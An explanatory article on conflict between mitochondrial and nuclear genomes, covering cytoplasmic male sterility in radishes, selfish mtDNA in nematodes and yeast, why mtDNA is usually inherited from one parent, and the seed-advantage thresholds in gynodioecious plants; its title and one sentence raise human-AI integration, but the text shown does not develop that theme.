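# Conflict between mitochondrial and nuclear genomes, and what it implies for human-AI integration

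## Two genomes in one cell and how each is inherited

Mitochondria are the compartments inside plant, animal and fungal cells that release energy from food by respiration. They carry a small genome, the mitochondrial genome (mtDNA). The chromosomes in the cell nucleus make up a separate nuclear genome. A cell needs both genomes to respire. But the two are inherited differently, and a mitochondrial gene can spread even though it reduces the transmission of nuclear genes in the same organism. Biologists call this mitonuclear conflict.

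The radish is a well-studied case. Radish flowers normally make both pollen and seeds, but in some Japanese radishes a mitochondrial gene named *orf138* stops the flowers from making working pollen. Its protein is present in almost every tissue, yet leaves and female organs develop normally and only the pollen fails, according to *Mechanism and Utilization of Ogura Cytoplasmic Male Sterility in Cruciferae Crops* (Ren, Si and colleagues, 2022). The condition is called cytoplasmic male sterility (CMS), after the cytoplasm, the part of the cell outside the nucleus. A nuclear gene named *Rfo* can restore the pollen. Its protein attaches to the RNA copied from *orf138* and blocks the cell from translating that RNA into protein. Nuclear genes that restore pollen in CMS plants are called restorer genes (Rf).

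Both genes occur in wild plants. More than 40% of Japanese wild radishes carry *orf138*, and more than 90% of the wild plants surveyed carry at least one restorer, as Yamagishi, Jikuya and colleagues (2021) report in *A single nucleotide substitution in the coding region of Ogura male sterile gene*. Only about 15% carry *Rfo* itself, so other restorers must be common. Restoring fertility also depends on a precise match between the two genes. One radish variety has two good copies of *Rfo* but still makes no pollen, because its *orf138* differs by a single nucleotide (one letter of the DNA sequence) at the place where the *Rfo* protein would attach. Botanists know of CMS in more than 140 plant species.

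This is surprising, because the two genomes have shared a cell for about two billion years and neither can survive without the other. It also bears on whether joining humans and AI systems closely enough would give them the same interests.

### A bacterium inside another cell

The ancestors of mitochondria were free-living bacteria. One of them came to live inside an archaeon, a member of a second group of simple single-celled organisms, and its descendants passed to the daughter cells whenever the host divided. An organism that lives inside another's cells is called an endosymbiont, so this event is known as the endosymbiotic origin of mitochondria. All eukaryotes, the organisms whose cells have a nucleus, descend from the merged cell.

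The merger seems to have happened once. A rival hypothesis holds that the much reduced mitochondria of metamonads, a group of single-celled organisms, came from a different bacterium. In that case, metamonad genomes should contain hardly any genes from the alphaproteobacteria, the bacterial group that included the ancestor of other mitochondria. *Phylogenetic ancestry of Metamonada proteins points to a common origin of mitochondria in all eukaryotes* (2026) reports 14 gene families of alphaproteobacterial ancestry among 97 proteins found only in the reduced organelles. None of the 14 occurs in the oxymonads, metamonads that have no such organelle, as one would expect if the genes came in with the bacterium.

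Dating the merger is harder, because no branching point in the family tree of species corresponds to it. The most recent estimate comes from Kay, Spang and colleagues (2025), in *Dated gene duplications elucidate the evolutionary assembly of eukaryotes*. They used a molecular clock, a method that converts differences between gene sequences into time, and set its rate with 18 fossil calibrations. They estimate that the mitochondrial line split from its closest known bacterial relatives 2.37 to 2.13 billion years ago, and that the last common ancestor of living eukaryotes lived 1.80 to 1.67 billion years ago. That ancestor already had mitochondria, so the merger must have happened between the split and the ancestor's lifetime.

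To narrow the interval, Kay and colleagues dated duplications of genes that came from the bacterium. Duplicate genes accumulate far more readily in eukaryotes than in bacteria, so a burst of them suggests that the bacterium was already living inside the host cell. The earliest duplications date to around 2.2 billion years ago. Some of these genes encode parts of the machinery that brings proteins into the mitochondrion, which a free-living bacterium would not have needed. Kay and colleagues conclude that the symbiosis had probably begun by about then.

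Earlier molecular clock studies put the split of the mitochondrial line anywhere from 2.70 to 0.91 billion years ago, so I would not rely on the second digit of the date.

Speijer (2026), in *Eukaryogenesis*, also objects that an oxygen-using bacterium inside a host unused to oxygen would have produced reactive compounds that damage DNA. The host's genes would then have mutated faster, which could make their duplications look older than they are. This weakens Kay and colleagues' conclusion that the host already had a nucleus and an internal skeleton when the bacterium arrived more than it weakens their date for the merger, which rests on the bacterial genes. A separate analysis, *Environmental phylogenetics supports a steady diversification of crown eukaryotes starting from the mid-Proterozoic* (2026), places the last common ancestor at about 1.78 billion years ago, or about 2.05 billion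 if a disputed fossil alga has been correctly identified. Both dates are compatible with a merger by 2.2 billion years ago.

### What the mitochondrion kept

Bacterial genomes typically encode thousands of proteins. The most gene-rich mtDNA known encodes 66, according to *Comparative analysis of mitochondrial proteomes across the tree of life* (Chen, Stefely and colleagues, 2026). Human mtDNA has 37 genes. Thirteen encode proteins, and the other 24 encode RNA molecules that help build those proteins. Chen and colleagues count 1,135 different proteins in human mitochondria, so the nuclear genome encodes about 99% of them.

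Plants have kept somewhat more genes in their mtDNA. The mtDNA of thale cress, the standard laboratory plant, is some twenty times as long as the human one and has roughly 30 protein-coding genes of known function. Some of these genes encode proteins of the mitochondrion's own ribosomes, the structures that assemble proteins. Animal mtDNA has lost all of its ribosomal protein genes, as Shahbazi, Sharbrough and colleagues (2026) note in *Causes and consequences of cytonuclear incompatibility in hybrids of flowering plants*. They estimate that plant nuclei encode about 2,000 mitochondrial proteins.

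Some of the missing genes disappeared entirely, and others moved to the nucleus. In a transfer, a copy of a mitochondrial gene ends up in a nuclear chromosome. For a time both copies work, so the cell can lose either one without harm. If it loses the mitochondrial copy, the transfer is complete, and the cell makes the protein outside the mitochondrion from the nuclear gene and imports it. Selection among mtDNA molecules may have contributed to this process, since a molecule without the gene is shorter and may replicate faster, but this remains a hypothesis.

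The nucleus took over many of the bacterium's old genes, but much of the modern mitochondrion has other sources. When Chen and colleagues reconstructed the mitochondrion of the last common ancestor, they could trace only about 15% of its bacterial and archaeal contributions to alphaproteobacteria.

The genes that remain in mtDNA are essential for respiration. Five large enzyme complexes carry out the main steps, and four of them combine subunits from both genomes, as Camus, Alexander-Lawrie and colleagues (2022) describe in *Inheritance through the cytoplasm*. All 13 proteins that human mtDNA encodes belong to those four complexes. Because the subunits touch, a badly fitting one from either genome can stop the whole complex. Some anaerobic and parasitic lineages have lost their mtDNA entirely, but they have also lost this form of respiration.

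### Two routes to the next generation

Each egg or sperm cell carries one of the parent's two copies of each ordinary nuclear gene, so any particular copy has an even chance of reaching each offspring, whether the parent is male or female. In most animals and flowering plants, mtDNA passes only through the egg, which is called maternal inheritance. A male gets mitochondria from his mother and depends on them all his life, but he does not normally pass them on.

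Two of the radish crosses by Yamagishi and colleagues show both routes of inheritance. The researchers pollinated two male-sterile varieties with pollen from one hybrid plant, and all the offspring inherited a copy of *Rfo* from that pollen. All 34 offspring of the first mother made pollen, but only 11 of the second mother's 33 did. Of the characteristics the researchers checked, the two mothers differed only in their version of *orf138*, and *Rfo* does not work on the second mother's version. Her 11 fertile offspring apparently made pollen because of a different nuclear restorer, also inherited from the father.

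Mitochondria usually come from the mother, but there are exceptions. Camus and colleagues list cucumbers, in which they come from the father, and baker's yeast, in which they come from both parents. Male blue mussels pass a separate line of mtDNA to their sons. Researchers also find small amounts of paternal mtDNA in most species they sample carefully enough. Inheritance from one parent probably evolved because it limits competition among different mtDNA copies in the same cell.

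A small family tree shows what the usual rule means for a son. The letters stand for types of mtDNA.

```
              Anna (A)  x  Ben (B)
                        |
            +-----------+-----------+
            |                       |
    Clara (A) x Emil (E)    David (A) x Greta (G)
            |                       |
         Ida (A)                 Hugo (G)
```

Anna's daughter Clara and son David both have Anna's mtDNA, and Clara passes it on to her child Ida. David doesn't pass it on, however many children he has. His son Hugo gets his mtDNA from his own mother, Greta.

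Each copy of a nuclear gene in Anna has a one-in-two chance of passing to David and then a one-in-two chance of passing from David to Hugo, so its chance of reaching Hugo is one in four. Its chance of reaching Ida through Clara is the same. A mutation that made David infertile would therefore stop Anna's nuclear genes from being passed on through him, but it would not affect the inheritance of her mtDNA, which he could not pass on anyway.

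The same arithmetic applies to a plant that is both male and female. Every seed has one seed parent and one pollen parent, so across a population pollen transmits half of the nuclear genes that seeds inherit. It transmits no mtDNA when inheritance is maternal. A mitochondrial gene that abolishes pollen therefore doesn't directly reduce its own transmission, and it can spread if the plant makes more seeds as a result.

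### Evolutionary interest and conflict

The two genomes can thus be said to have different interests in pollen. A gene's evolutionary interest is shorthand for whatever would increase its transmission to later generations. Variants that raise their own transmission tend to become more common, and those that lower it tend to become rarer. The term does not imply any wish, plan or awareness, and it does not refer to the welfare of the plant or animal, which may suffer from a variant that spreads.

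Two genomes can share interests, in this sense, over most traits and still have different interests over others. Healthy leaves help a radish make seeds, and seeds carry both genomes, so selection on the two genomes generally favors the same leaf traits. Selection on pollen traits can act in opposite directions for the two genomes.

*Selfish Mitonuclear Conflict* (Havird, Forsythe and colleagues, 2019) defines conflict as cases in which "opposing selection pressures act on mitochondrial and nuclear genomes". Its example is a mutation that increases the transmission of the mitochondrial genome and reduces that of the nuclear genome. Conflict under this definition requires a change to some trait that selection would favour in one genome and oppose in the other, so a cell that works badly is not enough to show it.

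### Incompatibility is a different problem

Mitochondrial and nuclear genomes can also harm an organism by working poorly together, a problem called mitonuclear incompatibility. Suppose one population splits into two. In each, mitochondrial and nuclear genes keep changing, and selection removes combinations that fail. But while the populations are separate, the mitochondrial genes of one never occur with the nuclear genes of the other, so selection can't remove the combinations that would fail. If the populations later interbreed, some of their offspring may inherit such combinations.

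Swordtail fish provide a severe example. In *A lethal mitonuclear incompatibility in complex I of natural hybrids*, Moran, Payne and colleagues (2024) studied two Mexican species that separated about 250,000 generations ago and now hybridise in the wild. They bred second-generation hybrids in the laboratory, all with mitochondria from the same species, and determined the ancestry of 943 of them across the genome. At any nuclear gene, a quarter of the fish should have inherited both copies from the other species. Only 0.1% of the survivors had done so in one region of chromosome 13, and 3% in a region of chromosome 6.

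The evidence in each region points to a gene for a subunit of complex I, the first complex in the respiratory chain. Both subunits touch proteins that the mtDNA encodes. Embryos with the chromosome 13 mismatch stopped developing at a stage normally reached in the first week of a three- to four-week gestation. An embryo that dies passes on neither its nuclear genes nor its mtDNA, so the mismatch gives neither genome an advantage.

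Past conflict may still contribute to such mismatches. *The Red Queen in mitochondria* (2015) describes an arms-race model in which harmful mitochondrial changes spread alongside selfish ones and nuclear genes evolve to compensate, so two populations diverge even in identical environments. The swordtail result is consistent with that history but can be explained without it.

In plants the two problems are easy to confuse, because either could explain why hybrids often fail to make pollen. Shahbazi and colleagues treat this sterility as a consequence of mismatched genomes. Havird and colleagues argue that in flowering plants the cause is often instead a selfish mitochondrial gene that restorer genes suppressed in its home population. The hybrid is sterile because it inherits the selfish gene without the restorers.

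Evidence from monkeyflowers supports the second reading. Plants at Iron Mountain in Oregon have a mitochondrial sterility gene and two closely linked nuclear restorers, and the sterility appears in hybrids with a related species. If the restorers spread because of the sterility gene, their part of the genome should show signs of strong recent selection where that gene occurs. In *Selfish evolution of cytonuclear hybrid incompatibility in Mimulus*, Case, Finseth and colleagues (2016) compared Iron Mountain with a neighbouring population that lacks the sterility gene and found such signs only at Iron Mountain. One of the two restorer genes showed unusually low variation in both populations, which weakens the contrast slightly, but the overall pattern is hard to explain if the genes merely drifted apart.

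When nuclear genes restore fertility, they can hide the conflict completely. Yamagishi and colleagues describe European populations of a wild radish species that make pollen normally even though they carry an old form of *orf138* that is linked with male sterility elsewhere. Probably at least one restorer gene is widespread in these populations. If so, male sterility would appear only after a cross separated *orf138* from the restorer.

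## Competition among mitochondrial genomes and inheritance from one parent

The radish gene *orf138* can spread because pollen transmits no mtDNA. Mitochondrial genes can also spread at their carriers' expense through competition that begins inside the cell. A cell has two copies of an ordinary nuclear gene and replicates each once before it divides. A human cell contains a thousand or more copies of mtDNA, some of which replicate many times and others not at all. Cell division then distributes them between the daughter cells at random. A copy that replicates faster than the rest leaves more descendants in the cell, whether or not it contributes to respiration.

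Competition among mitochondrial genomes matters only if the copies differ. Heteroplasmy, the presence of more than one mtDNA variant in the same cell or individual, arises whenever a single copy mutates, so most individuals have some at some point in their lives.

### Selection at two levels

Selection acts only weakly on the usefulness of a single copy of the mitochondrial genome. Haig (2016), in *Intracellular evolution of mitochondrial DNA (mtDNA)*, illustrates this with an imagined cell that has 1,000 copies. If a mutation reduces one copy's contribution to respiration by 10%, the cell loses only 0.01% of its capacity, and it could make up the loss by adding a single copy. A mutation that improved one copy by 10% would likewise increase the cell's capacity by only 0.01%.

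Suppose instead that a mutation makes one copy replicate 10% faster than the other 999. After *t* rounds of replication, the expected ratio of mutant to normal copies is 1.1^*t* / 999. If chance doesn't eliminate the mutant while it is rare, it will make up about half of the cell's mtDNA after roughly 70 rounds, even if the mutation impairs respiration.

Haig calls this the "tragedy of the cytoplasmic commons", after the ecologist Garrett Hardin's account of herders who overgraze a shared pasture because each gains by adding another animal. Respiration benefits every mtDNA copy in the cell, while fast replication benefits only the copy that has it. The problem gets worse as the number of copies per cell rises, because each copy then has a smaller effect on the cell. Genes that moved to the nucleus escaped this problem because each has only one or two copies per cell, so a faulty copy has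 a real effect on the cell.

However, cells also compete with other cells, and organisms with other organisms. A cell full of poor mitochondria may divide slowly, and an animal full of such cells may leave fewer offspring. How common a variant becomes depends on the balance between selection within cells and selection among cells and among organisms. Biologists call an mtDNA variant selfish if it has an advantage in transmission but is useless or harmful to its carrier. The term "selfish", like "evolutionary interest", doesn't imply intention.

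### Yeast, worms and flies

Baker's yeast can live without respiration by fermenting sugar, so a cell with broken mtDNA survives. It grows slowly and forms a small colony, so such mutants are called petites. Their mtDNA often lacks large sections and has extra copies of the sequences where replication is thought to begin, which may attract more of the replication machinery. Havird and colleagues point out that when yeast grows without oxygen, intact mtDNA gives a cell little advantage, and defective mtDNA can replace it completely.

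Nematode worms can't live without respiration, so a defective mtDNA can become common in them but can't completely replace normal mtDNA. The best-studied example in the laboratory worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is a deletion named *uaDf5*, which removes all or part of 11 genes. Worms that carry it lay eggs more slowly and have less mobile sperm, according to *A persistent mitochondrial deletion reduces fitness and sperm performance in heteroplasmic populations*. Even so, the deletion persists in laboratory strains, where it makes up about 60% of each worm's mtDNA.

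Gitschlag, Tate and Patel (2020), in *Nutrient status shapes selfish mitochondrial genome dynamics across different levels of selection*, measured selection within worms separately from selection among worms. They measured selection within worms by tracking 30 isolated family lines. Embryos had a lower share of mtDNA with the deletion than their mothers, but the share rose as they grew, and by adulthood it was higher on average than the mother's. The rise was smaller when the mother's share was already high. They measured selection among worms by raising carriers of the deletion on the same plates as normal worms for ten generations. Carriers declined in all eight replicate populations. On control plates with only carriers, the share of mtDNA with the deletion stayed near 60%.

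Gitschlag and colleagues propose that the two forces balance and so keep the deletion stable. The mixed plates suggest that the deletion persists in the laboratory strain partly because the strain contains no worms without it.

It is less clear how the deleted copies gain their advantage. They are shorter, so they might finish replicating sooner, but *Dissecting the sequential evolution of a selfish mitochondrial genome in Caenorhabditis elegans* (Dubie, Katju and Bergthorsson, 2024) notes that experiments in *C. elegans* have not supported this. That also weakens the idea that faster replication of shorter molecules helped move mitochondrial genes into the nucleus. A better-supported explanation is that cells respond to poor respiration by making more mtDNA, and this response favours the deleted copies that caused the problem. In *C. elegans*, a protein called ATFS-1 accumulates in badly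 working mitochondria and helps the replication enzyme attach to the mtDNA there. Food also matters, because when Gitschlag and colleagues diluted the worms' food a hundredfold, the deletion no longer increased as the worms grew.

Researchers have made whole mtDNAs compete in fruit flies by introducing a foreign one alongside the native one. The outcome depended on the non-coding region that contains the origin of replication. Havird and colleagues report that a harmful mtDNA outcompeted the other only when the two were distantly related, which suggests that mixing mtDNA from different families is more dangerous than new mutations within a family.

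Fewer examples come from the wild. *A battle for transmission* (Klucnika and Ma, 2019) cites natural variants in the fruit fly *Drosophila subobscura* that reduce the fitness of both sexes. Another variant, found in Australian starlings, has a moderate advantage within cells and lowers the bird's fitness. Such cases are hard to find because biologists notice a fast-replicating mtDNA only if it also carries a harmful mutation.

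### Experiments with small populations

If selection among organisms holds back selfish mtDNA, selfish variants should become more common when that selection is weak. Experimenters can weaken it by shrinking the population. When a single randomly chosen worm produces each generation, healthy worms have almost no advantage over sickly ones, but the mtDNA copies inside each worm still compete.

Phillips, Coleman-Hulbert and colleagues (2015), in *Selfish Mitochondrial DNA Proliferates and Diversifies*, tried this with *Caenorhabditis briggsae*, a related worm in which natural populations already carry a selfish deletion. They kept five lines of each of six strains at each of four population sizes (1, 10, 100 and 1,000) for up to 50 generations, which gave 30 lines per size. Every five generations they searched the mtDNA for deletions other than the known one. They found them in 11 of the lines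 kept at one worm, 7 at ten, 1 at a hundred and none at a thousand.

Some of these deletions appeared in several lines of the same strain, so they were probably present at the start at levels too low to detect. The known deletion also tended to increase in the small populations, and it declined in some of the largest. Phillips and colleagues estimate that the odds of a higher score on their five-step scale of deletions were 22 times as high at a population size of 1 as at 1,000, but the 95% interval runs from 2.7 to 178, so the counts of lines are more informative. An earlier experiment with yeast showed the same pattern, with selfish mtDNA staying common only in small populations.

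Chance alone can also make a harmful variant common in small populations. In *Friend turned foe*, Sequeira, O'Keefe and colleagues (2024) designed an experiment to separate chance from a real advantage within worms. They founded 15 lines from the offspring of one *C. elegans* worm in which 34% of the mtDNA carried a deletion named *meuDf1*, and continued each line with a single worm per generation. Chance alone would make the lines drift apart but leave their average near 34%. Instead, the average rose to 56% by the fifth generation and 77% by the tenth.

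The deletion did this even though it severely harmed its carriers, which produced about 112 offspring each, compared with 308 for normal worms. Sequeira and colleagues also set up six populations with equal numbers of carriers and normal worms. The ratio of carriers to normal worms fell by an average of 41% each generation, and after seven generations the researchers could no longer detect carriers in four of the six populations. The deletion can therefore more than double its share within worms or disappear from a population, depending on whether its carriers have to compete with normal worms.

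A selfish mtDNA can also accumulate further damage. Dubie and colleagues studied a *C. elegans* line, again propagated through a single worm each generation, in which a deletion in another gene rose from 38% of the mtDNA at generation 71 to 90% at generation 96. Three more mutations then spread on the molecules carrying the deletion, although they reduced the worms' fitness further. When the researchers restarted evolution from frozen worms of different generations, the results suggested that two of the three mutations helped the deletion to spread, but the researchers don't know how.

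### What limits the competition

Most mtDNA in most organisms still works, so something must usually limit selfish variants. One limit is that, in all eukaryotes, the nuclear genome encodes the machinery that replicates mtDNA. A mitochondrial mutation therefore can't produce a faster enzyme, though it can change the sequences the enzyme attaches to, as seems to have happened in petites. In animals, the region that controls replication changes faster than the rest of the mtDNA. Biologists usually take this to mean that few changes there do harm, but Haig suggests that competition for replication may also have contributed.

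Cells also destroy faulty mitochondria, a process called mitophagy. Mitochondria repeatedly fuse into networks and break up again, and the cell digests fragments that fail to maintain enough voltage across their membranes. Any mtDNA in those fragments is destroyed too, so the survival of an mtDNA copy depends partly on how well it works. Mitophagy is less effective at removing faulty genes for transfer RNAs, small molecules used in making proteins. Transfer RNAs probably pass between mitochondria when these fuse, so a fragment with a faulty gene can still function by using working molecules from other mitochondria. That may explain why mutations in these genes cause a disproportionate share of inherited mitochondrial disease.

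Judging each copy separately has another weakness, which Haig illustrates with poultry. Breeders who selected the best-performing hens individually also favoured behaviour that reduced the performance of other hens in the group. They raised the total yield by selecting whole groups instead. For mtDNA, the corresponding group is the cell.

The female germline (the line of cells that produces eggs) offers ample opportunity for selection of this kind. At 20 weeks, a human fetus has about seven million follicles, each with one egg cell. About 400,000 remain at birth and 200,000 at puberty, and a woman ovulates only a few hundred. Haig suggests that differences in mitochondrial quality are one reason for the losses. The losses alone don't show this, since the egg cells might die for other reasons, but experiments with mice indicate that the female germline eliminates most harmful mtDNA. In *C.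 elegans*, the cells that give rise to the germline lower their share of *uaDf5* before they multiply, according to *Independent regulation of mitochondrial DNA quantity and quality in Caenorhabditis elegans*.

Selection among egg cells requires differences among them, which a bottleneck in mtDNA numbers creates. A mature human egg contains about 200,000 copies of mtDNA. For the first days after fertilisation, the embryo's cells divide without replicating their mtDNA, so the number of copies per cell falls. The earliest germ cells each contain fewer than ten mitochondria, with roughly 200 copies of mtDNA in all. The number then rises to about 6,000 in each egg cell of the resting ovary and returns to 200,000 before ovulation.

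If 10% of the mother's mtDNA has a harmful mutation and each germ cell receives *n* copies at random, the share of mutant copies varies among germ cells with a standard deviation of √(0.1 × 0.9 / *n*). With 200,000 copies, that is 0.07 percentage points, so the cells are practically identical. With 200 copies, it is about 2 points. If the mtDNA is passed on in ten mitochondria, each containing only mutant or only normal copies, *n* is 10 and the standard deviation is about 9.5 points. About a third of the germ cells would then carry no mutant copies, and a quarter would carry 20% or more.

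It is less obvious why selection would favour a nuclear gene that enforces the bottleneck. Nuclear genes are separated from their mtDNA whenever a son passes them on. A nuclear variant that does nothing to improve mtDNA will therefore soon benefit from being paired with good mtDNA that another variant helped to preserve. Haig concludes that the bottleneck must bring a benefit within a single generation, which it could do if the mother's body discards poor egg cells before using many resources on them.

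The bottleneck is also a risk. A selfish copy that passes through it may make up a large part of the offspring's mtDNA.

### Why inheritance from one parent evolved

All these checks operate within one family's mtDNA. Inheritance from one parent keeps the mtDNA of different families separate. According to the selfish-mitochondrion hypothesis, this form of inheritance evolved because it stops selfish variants from spreading into new families.

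The advantage is easy to calculate in the simplest case. Take a population of constant size, in which each individual has two offspring on average, and a rare mtDNA variant that reduces its carrier's offspring by a fraction *s*. If both sexes pass the variant to all their offspring, a carrier leaves 2(1 − *s*) new carriers, so the variant spreads as long as *s* is below one half. If only females pass it on, a female carrier leaves 2(1 − *s*) new carriers and a male carrier leaves none. The average is 1 − *s*, so the variant declines if it does any harm.

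Mathematical models from the 1990s confirmed that a nuclear gene that blocks one parent's mtDNA could spread for this reason. Radzvilavicius recounts in *Beyond the "selfish mitochondrion" theory of uniparental inheritance* that in one of these models, by Ian Hastings, the gene reached only moderate frequencies and some matings always stayed biparental. This falls short of the strict exclusion seen in many species.

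Two experiments with fungi test the idea more directly. Baker's yeast inherits mtDNA from both parents, and *Rapid evolution of cheating mitochondrial genomes in small yeast populations* (2013) reports that selfish mtDNA evolved when the experimenters forced the yeast to outcross, even in populations that they repeatedly reduced to small numbers. The other fungus, *Cryptococcus neoformans*, normally inherits mtDNA from one parent. Its mtDNA can contain introns (stretches of DNA inserted into genes) that encode an enzyme for copying themselves into mtDNA that lacks them. *Deletion of the sex-determining gene SXI1α enhances the spread of mitochondrial introns* reports that these introns spread more when researchers removed a nuclear gene needed for one-parent inheritance.

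These results show that inheritance from one parent restrains selfish mtDNA today, but not that it evolved for that purpose, which Radzvilavicius doubts. That hypothesis requires selfish variants to arise steadily, but most harmful mutations probably give no advantage in replication. The yeast experiment gives this objection some support, because selfish variants were rare among spontaneous petites.

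Radzvilavicius prefers an explanation that applies to any harmful mutation. If a gamete with ten mutant copies fuses with a gamete that has none, and the merged cell divides, each daughter cell receives about five. The cells become more alike, so selection has fewer differences to act on. If only one gamete contributes mtDNA, some cells will have many mutant copies and others few, and selection can remove the cells with the most. *Uniparental Inheritance Promotes Adaptive Evolution in Cytoplasmic Genomes* (Christie and Beekman, 2016) reports a similar benefit for useful mutations in a computer model.

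This account also has a difficulty, because mixing mtDNA lineages can help immediately, while the benefit of keeping them apart comes later. Cells often work normally until mutant copies exceed some 60 to 80% of their mtDNA, and mixing can bring a bad lineage back below that threshold. A nuclear gene for one-parent inheritance gains from the later benefit only if it stays with the same mtDNA for long enough.

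A third possibility is that heteroplasmy is harmful in itself. Mice with a mixture of two mtDNA types suffered ill effects, although mice with either type alone were healthy. Havird and colleagues suggest that competition between the two types may have caused the harm. If so, this explanation overlaps with the first.

Camus and colleagues point out that many single-celled species with gametes of equal size also inherit mtDNA from one parent. This is evidence against the older idea that inheritance from the mother is a by-product of eggs being much larger than sperm. The other explanations are compatible with one another, and all of them imply that mixing mtDNA from two parents is harmful in the long run. Selfish replication is probably part of the reason for one-parent inheritance, but the evidence doesn't establish that it was the main one.

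### Many mechanisms and some exceptions

Organisms exclude one parent's mtDNA in very different ways. Mammalian eggs destroy the sperm's mitochondria after fertilisation. Male fruit flies remove mtDNA from their sperm beforehand. *Cryptococcus* breaks down the mtDNA of one mating type in the fertilised cell, and fission yeast sorts the two parents' mitochondria into different spores. Exclusion must have evolved many times, or new mechanisms must have repeatedly replaced old ones. Biologists can't tell whether the last common ancestor of eukaryotes excluded one parent's mtDNA.

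A conflict between nuclear genes in mothers and fathers might explain this turnover. Radzvilavicius, Lane and Pomiankowski (2017), in *Sexual conflict explains the extraordinary diversity of mechanisms regulating mitochondrial inheritance*, modelled what happens when either parent's genes control the sperm's mitochondria. Genes that act in the mother or the fertilised egg tend to stay with her mtDNA, so they gain from the long-term benefits of strictly excluding the father's. Genes that act in the father are less closely tied to any mtDNA and gain more from the short-term benefits of mixing the two. In the model, maternal control led to complete exclusion, while paternal control let some of the father's mtDNA through. Each outcome favours new genes in the other parent that undo it.

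In most species, small amounts of paternal mtDNA turn up in offspring, and this paternal leakage occasionally even replaces the maternal line. Haig considers paternal transmission exceedingly rare in humans, while Havird and colleagues think it may be more common than biologists used to assume. Some plants do not follow the usual pattern of maternal inheritance. Bananas inherit mitochondria from the father and chloroplasts from the mother, and hybrid geraniums inherit both organelles from both parents. Many large groups of single-celled eukaryotes have hardly been studied.

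Where the rule does hold, it limits competition within cells, but males do not pass on their mtDNA. Selection can then preserve or improve mitochondrial genes only through their effects on females, so mutations that harm only males can accumulate. Limiting competition within cells therefore creates another conflict, over male function. Plants that make both pollen and seeds are especially prone to this conflict, because they may be able to use resources saved on pollen to make seeds.

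## How a mitochondrial gene that stops pollen production can spread

In some plant species, hermaphrodites, whose flowers make both pollen and seeds, grow in the same populations as females, whose flowers make only seeds. Botanists call this gynodioecy. Dias Mahadura, Šmerda and colleagues (2026) note in *How Do Females Persist?* that it occurs in fewer than 1% of flowering plants, but it is common in a few groups. Botanists have reported it in 71 species of the thistle genus *Cirsium*, about one in seven.

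Charles Darwin compared the fertility of female and hermaphrodite thyme plants and recognised that the persistence of females was a puzzle. A hermaphrodite can leave offspring through its own seeds and through pollen that fertilises other plants. A female can do so only through her seeds, so one would expect hermaphrodites to replace females.

McCauley and Olson (2008), in *Do Recent Findings in Plant Mitochondrial Molecular and Population Genetics Have Implications*, trace the explanation to two later researchers, Carl Correns and D. Lewis. Correns found that sex in these plants is partly inherited through the cytoplasm. Crosses can reveal this because a female must get pollen from a hermaphrodite. If her offspring are still mostly female, even though half their nuclear genes come from a father that makes pollen, the cause is probably something they inherit only from her. In 1941 Lewis calculated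 how common females should become under different kinds of inheritance. McCauley and Olson credit him with establishing that cytoplasmic and nuclear genes jointly determine sex in gynodioecious plants, and that this is a case of genetic conflict.

### How many extra seeds a female needs

Whether a sterility gene spreads depends on the female advantage, F, which is the seed output of a female divided by that of a hermaphrodite. If F is 1.2, a female makes 20% more seeds than a hermaphrodite.

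Suppose the plants in a large population are hermaphrodites that bear one seed each on average. None pollinates itself, and there is enough pollen for every flower. A mutation then appears that turns its carriers into females that bear F seeds each.

If the mutation is in the mtDNA, it is passed on only through seeds. A hermaphrodite passes its mtDNA to one seed and a female passes hers to F seeds, so the mutation spreads whenever F is greater than 1.

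If the mutation is in the nucleus, genes passed on through pollen count as well. A hermaphrodite supplies half of the nuclear genes in the one seed it bears. It also supplies half of those in the seeds it fathers on other plants, which average one per plant because every seed has one pollen parent and nearly all the plants make pollen. Its total is therefore 1. A female supplies half of the nuclear genes in F seeds, a total of F/2. The mutation spreads only if F/2 is greater than 1, so F has to be greater than 2.

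Suppose F is 1.2 and 1% of the plants carry a mitochondrial sterility gene. The odds (the ratio of carriers to other plants) start at 1 to 99 and grow 1.2-fold each generation. The gene reaches about 6% after 10 generations and 28% after 20, and it passes 50% after about 25 (ln 99 / ln 1.2). A nuclear gene with the same effect on the plant has a relative fitness of 1.2/2 = 0.6. Its odds shrink by 40% each generation, so it falls from 1% to about 0.006% in 10 generations.

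A nuclear gene that restores pollen gains more as the mitochondrial gene spreads and females become more common. When half of the plants are female, the population bears 1.1 seeds per plant, and each hermaphrodite fathers 2.2 of them. A hermaphrodite then transmits 0.5 sets of nuclear genes through its own seeds and 1.1 through its pollen, for a total of 1.6, compared with 0.6 for a female. In the computer simulations in *The evolutionary dynamics of cytoplasmic male sterility* (Frank, 1989), females increased when the matching restorer genes were absent and tended to decline when they were present.

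Self-pollination lowers both thresholds. Many hermaphrodites fertilise some of their own seeds, and the offspring often do badly because they inherit the same harmful mutations through both pollen and egg, an effect called inbreeding depression. Let *s* be the share of a hermaphrodite's seeds that come from its own pollen, and *d* the fraction by which inbreeding reduces the survival of those seeds. If a hermaphrodite's total seed output is counted as 1, its outcrossed seeds contribute 1 − *s* and its surviving selfed seeds contribute *s*(1 − *d*). These add up to 1 − *sd*, and a mitochondrial sterility gene spreads if F is greater than this total.

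For nuclear genes, a hermaphrodite transmits (1 − *s*)/2 through its outcrossed seeds and another (1 − *s*)/2 by pollinating other plants. It supplies all the nuclear genes in its selfed seeds, which adds *s*(1 − *d*). The sum is again 1 − *sd*. A female transmits F/2, so a nuclear sterility gene can spread only if F is greater than 2(1 − *sd*).

| | Mitochondrial gene spreads if | Nuclear gene spreads if |
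|---|---|---|
| No selfing | F > 1 | F > 2 |
| Selfing rate *s*, inbreeding depression *d* | F > 1 − *sd* | F > 2(1 − *sd*) |
| Example: *s* = 0.5, *d* = 0.4 | F > 0.8 | F > 1.6 |

In the example, the mitochondrial gene can spread even if females make somewhat fewer seeds than hermaphrodites, because more of their seeds survive. The nuclear threshold falls to 1 only when *sd* reaches 0.5. *Seed germination of gynodioecious species*, a 2020 review, likewise reports that females with nuclear male sterility need no extra seeds once *sd* exceeds 0.5.

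All this assumes strictly maternal inheritance, which McCauley and Olson think is less universal in plants than biologists once believed. If there is no selfing and a fraction *p* of seeds get their mtDNA from the pollen parent, a hermaphrodite transmits its mtDNA to 1 − *p* seeds as a mother and to *p* seeds as a father, while a female transmits hers to F(1 − *p*) seeds. The threshold becomes 1/(1 − *p*). It rises only from 1 to 1.01 if 1% of seeds inherit paternal mtDNA. If half of them did, it would reach 2, the threshold for a nuclear gene, so the twofold difference between the thresholds comes entirely from the route of inheritance.

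### Where the extra seeds come from

The usual explanation for a female advantage is that a plant that makes no pollen can use the saved resources to make seeds. Field measurements partly support this, but females also gain in other ways.

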